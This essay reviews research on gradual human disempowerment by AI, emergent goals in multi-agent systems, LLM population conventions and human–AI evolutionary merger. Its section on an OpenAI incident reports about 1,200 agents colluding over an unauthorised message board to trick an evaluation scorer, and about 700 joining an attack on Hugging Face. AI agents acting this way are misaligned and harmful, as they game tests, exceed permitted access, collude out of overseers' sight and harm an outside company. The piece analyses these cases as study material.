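1. Economies, states and other large systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
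3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a rich company uses its money to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

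This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from their rivals.

Most people have money because they work. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Prices steer production much as a virtual governor would, but they respond only to those who can pay. If AI did the work and the income no longer went to most people, prices would steer production toward whoever received it instead. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild outcome, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

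States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and sometimes they refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a hypothetical state funded by AI profits to today's rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their people less attention.

The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an ideology that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could produce and spread an ideology by themselves, it could survive without any living believers.

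The rentier comparison gives the argument some evidence, but it has limits. Norway has remained a democracy since finding large oil fields in 1969, but it was already democratic by then, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff it. No state has ever been able to do without people, so history can't show what such a state would do. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen these systems without human participation. They say this makes the danger easy to overlook, but it also means that the later steps in their argument are predictions without close precedents.

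### Ownership, law, votes and AI representatives

People who no longer worked could still live on what they owned. In Nash's terms, their capital would replace their labour as what they add. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting with most of the advantages. But many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations, so the example supports only the mild outcome.

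A more serious difficulty is that ownership is harder to withhold than work. Workers can stop working, but a machine keeps running even if somebody ignores its owner's rights, so owners need courts and police to enforce their claims. Many people also own very little, so somebody would have to give them a share first.

Laws could provide that share, require human approval for important decisions and restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures like these but expect most of them to be stopgaps. The more profitable a forbidden use of AI is, the more companies gain by getting around the ban, and a country that enforces it may fall behind others.

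That may be too pessimistic, because states can support people they don't need. Rich countries compete fiercely, yet they spend enormous sums on pensioners who will never work again. But today's workers have parents, expect to grow old themselves and pay for the system, so people whom the state does need want pensions to continue. The example therefore doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody.

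People who lose their jobs could still vote, as pensioners do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and carry them out. Voters might also get most of their information from AI. Votes matter partly because soldiers and officials accept the result. A president who loses an election but wants to stay in office needs many of them to help, but with automated forces he might need only a few. The value of the vote would then depend heavily on who could command those forces and whether anyone could stop them.

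AI systems could also represent people, for example by reading complicated laws for them and negotiating on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their remedies. Delegates would strengthen voice, but the bargaining example suggests a limit. After the collective buys its machine, cooperation gains the two sides only 10. Even a delegate that won all 10 for the member would raise the member's share only from 25 to 30, far below the original 45. A delegate might also gradually change what its owner asks for, so the owner would need a way to check on it.

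*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because AI companies still need customers with incomes and people to build power stations and data centres. Mass unemployment could reduce those incomes or cause unrest that stops construction, long before AI could replace everyone.

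An interruption would help people only if they used it to secure lasting protections. While the collective still needs its members, they can demand these in return for their work. But a promise to share the proceeds later would do little for them if the collective could break it once the machine arrived, so the protections would have to be hard to repeal, even for a state that no longer needed the people they protect.

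### New abilities and new goals in groups of AI agents

A collective of AI systems needs each member even less, because anyone with the software can make another copy. Copying also makes very large groups easy to assemble, which raises the question of whether they could acquire goals of their own.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A group has an emergent capability if it can do something that none of its members can do alone. For instance, one AI system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third make new chemicals. Together they might be able to design a dangerous compound that none of them could design alone.

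A group has an emergent goal if ascribing the goal to the group helps predict what it will do, but the goal doesn't fit any individual member. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to keep users engaged or to filter out content users don't want, but together the bots steer users' political views.

A group can have a new ability without a new goal, or the reverse. The three chemistry systems could have a new ability and still pursue exactly what their user asked for, and a group with a new goal might be very bad at achieving it.

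The moderation bots would need to do more than shift opinion to pass this test, which Hammond and colleagues take from Dennett. Suppose users learned to ignore one kind of post. If the bots then moved opinion in the same direction by other means, the shift would start to look like a goal, but if it stopped, it was probably a side effect. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, although swarms of simple robots had built large structures without central control.

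### A bias that single models didn't show at first

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents that all ran on the same language model. The agents were repeatedly paired at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a population.

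With all four models the researchers tested, the whole population settled on a single letter, and some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. In 10,000 trials, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. By its third interaction, the figure had risen to 56.3%. Agents then met and copied M more often, so its lead grew. The population was biased toward M even though no agent had begun with a measurable preference.

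However, the bias can be traced to the single model, which treated the letters differently, but only after certain experiences. If an agent had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An even-handed agent would have produced the same figure in both cases. A test with an empty memory couldn't detect this difference. Flint Ashery and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should test groups of models as well as single ones.

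Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed a convention spontaneously. The training data of language models probably includes research on games like this one, so the agents might just be repeating it. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice.

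In their *Reply*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out that this advice suits a game between two players. If every agent had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was "one opponent". Knowledge of earlier research might explain why agents repeat what works, but it doesn't explain why the population settles on M rather than Q.

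None of this makes M the population's goal. Llama 3.1 agents that all started with Q switched to M without an outside push, but a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without having a goal. Each agent responded to its recent interactions in its usual way, and the population drifted until those responses no longer changed it. Someone who knew how a single agent responds to each possible history could predict the drift, and ascribing a wish for M to the population would not improve the prediction.

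Populations also switched when the researchers added enough agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. This doesn't prove that such populations can't have goals, because a game with two letters gives them almost no way to pursue them.

### Whether 1,200 agents had an aim of their own

A more dramatic case is an incident at OpenAI that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

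Most of what the agents did together can be explained by aims they had individually, as when neighbours dig a well together because each of them wants water. The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Others were looking for the answers to their own tasks.

Some agents are harder to explain in this way, because they ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective". SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* describes the group as putting its objectives above individual goals. For these agents, the group's aim conflicted with the task each had started with. But they still represented that aim themselves, since they could say what they were giving up their runs for. Some also had little to lose, because they believed that the scorer would disqualify them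 anyway.

The group has some claim to be a collective agent. The agent that started the message board passed its work to another with a larger budget, which carried on, much as a new purchasing manager continues the search for coal. Knowing what the group was trying to find out would have helped someone predict the second agent's behaviour. But the group didn't control its members the way a tissue controls its cells. The online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part.

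So the incident is much better evidence of a shared aim than of an emergent one. It can't rule out an emergent aim, because the investigators couldn't question the main model involved and relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, where an aim that no agent represented wouldn't appear. A better way to look for such an aim would be to see what the group kept returning to after somebody disrupted it. Still, hundreds of agents that knowingly shared an aim were enough to attack a company.

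### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) considers a future in which people and AI come to depend on each other so deeply that natural selection acts on them as a unit. This would be a transition in individuality. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, the paper mainly compares this transition to the origin of complex cells.

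For AI to become part of an individual, and not just a tool people use every day, human–AI systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation in ways that let selection act on the combination. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* sets out these conditions in describing a 2026 article by Rainey.

Suppose every family had its own AI system that helped raise the children, and each child took an adapted copy into a new household. The combinations of family and system would then meet these conditions, and selection could favour those that raised more children.

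Today, however, millions of people use the same few models, companies often replace those models, and children needn't use the ones their parents used. Models spread through sales and downloads, not through their users' children, which makes them more like a bacterium that can move to new hosts than like a mitochondrion, which is inherited. An AI system that caused its users to have fewer children could therefore still spread widely.

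One might also object that AI is a human product, whereas the ancestors of mitochondria lived independently before they joined a cell. According to the Max Planck Society, Rainey argues in his 2026 article that a lineage can produce a new component from within itself and later become part of a larger individual with it. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but the combination would still have to meet the conditions on variation and inheritance.

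According to a press release on the German science news service idw about the 2025 article, the parts lost their autonomy in many past transitions, but the resulting forms of organisation were more complex and stable. Stability that is good for the whole may not be good for the parts. The press release also says that the outcome will depend less on technology than on how societies and institutions shape the relationship.

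Such a merger would threaten people differently from gradual disempowerment. The larger individual would still need its human parts, but they would have no outside option. In the bargaining example, a member with no outside option gets 35 if it adds 70 and 0 if it adds nothing. Even the 35 assumes that the member can still refuse to cooperate, which a mitochondrion probably cannot do.
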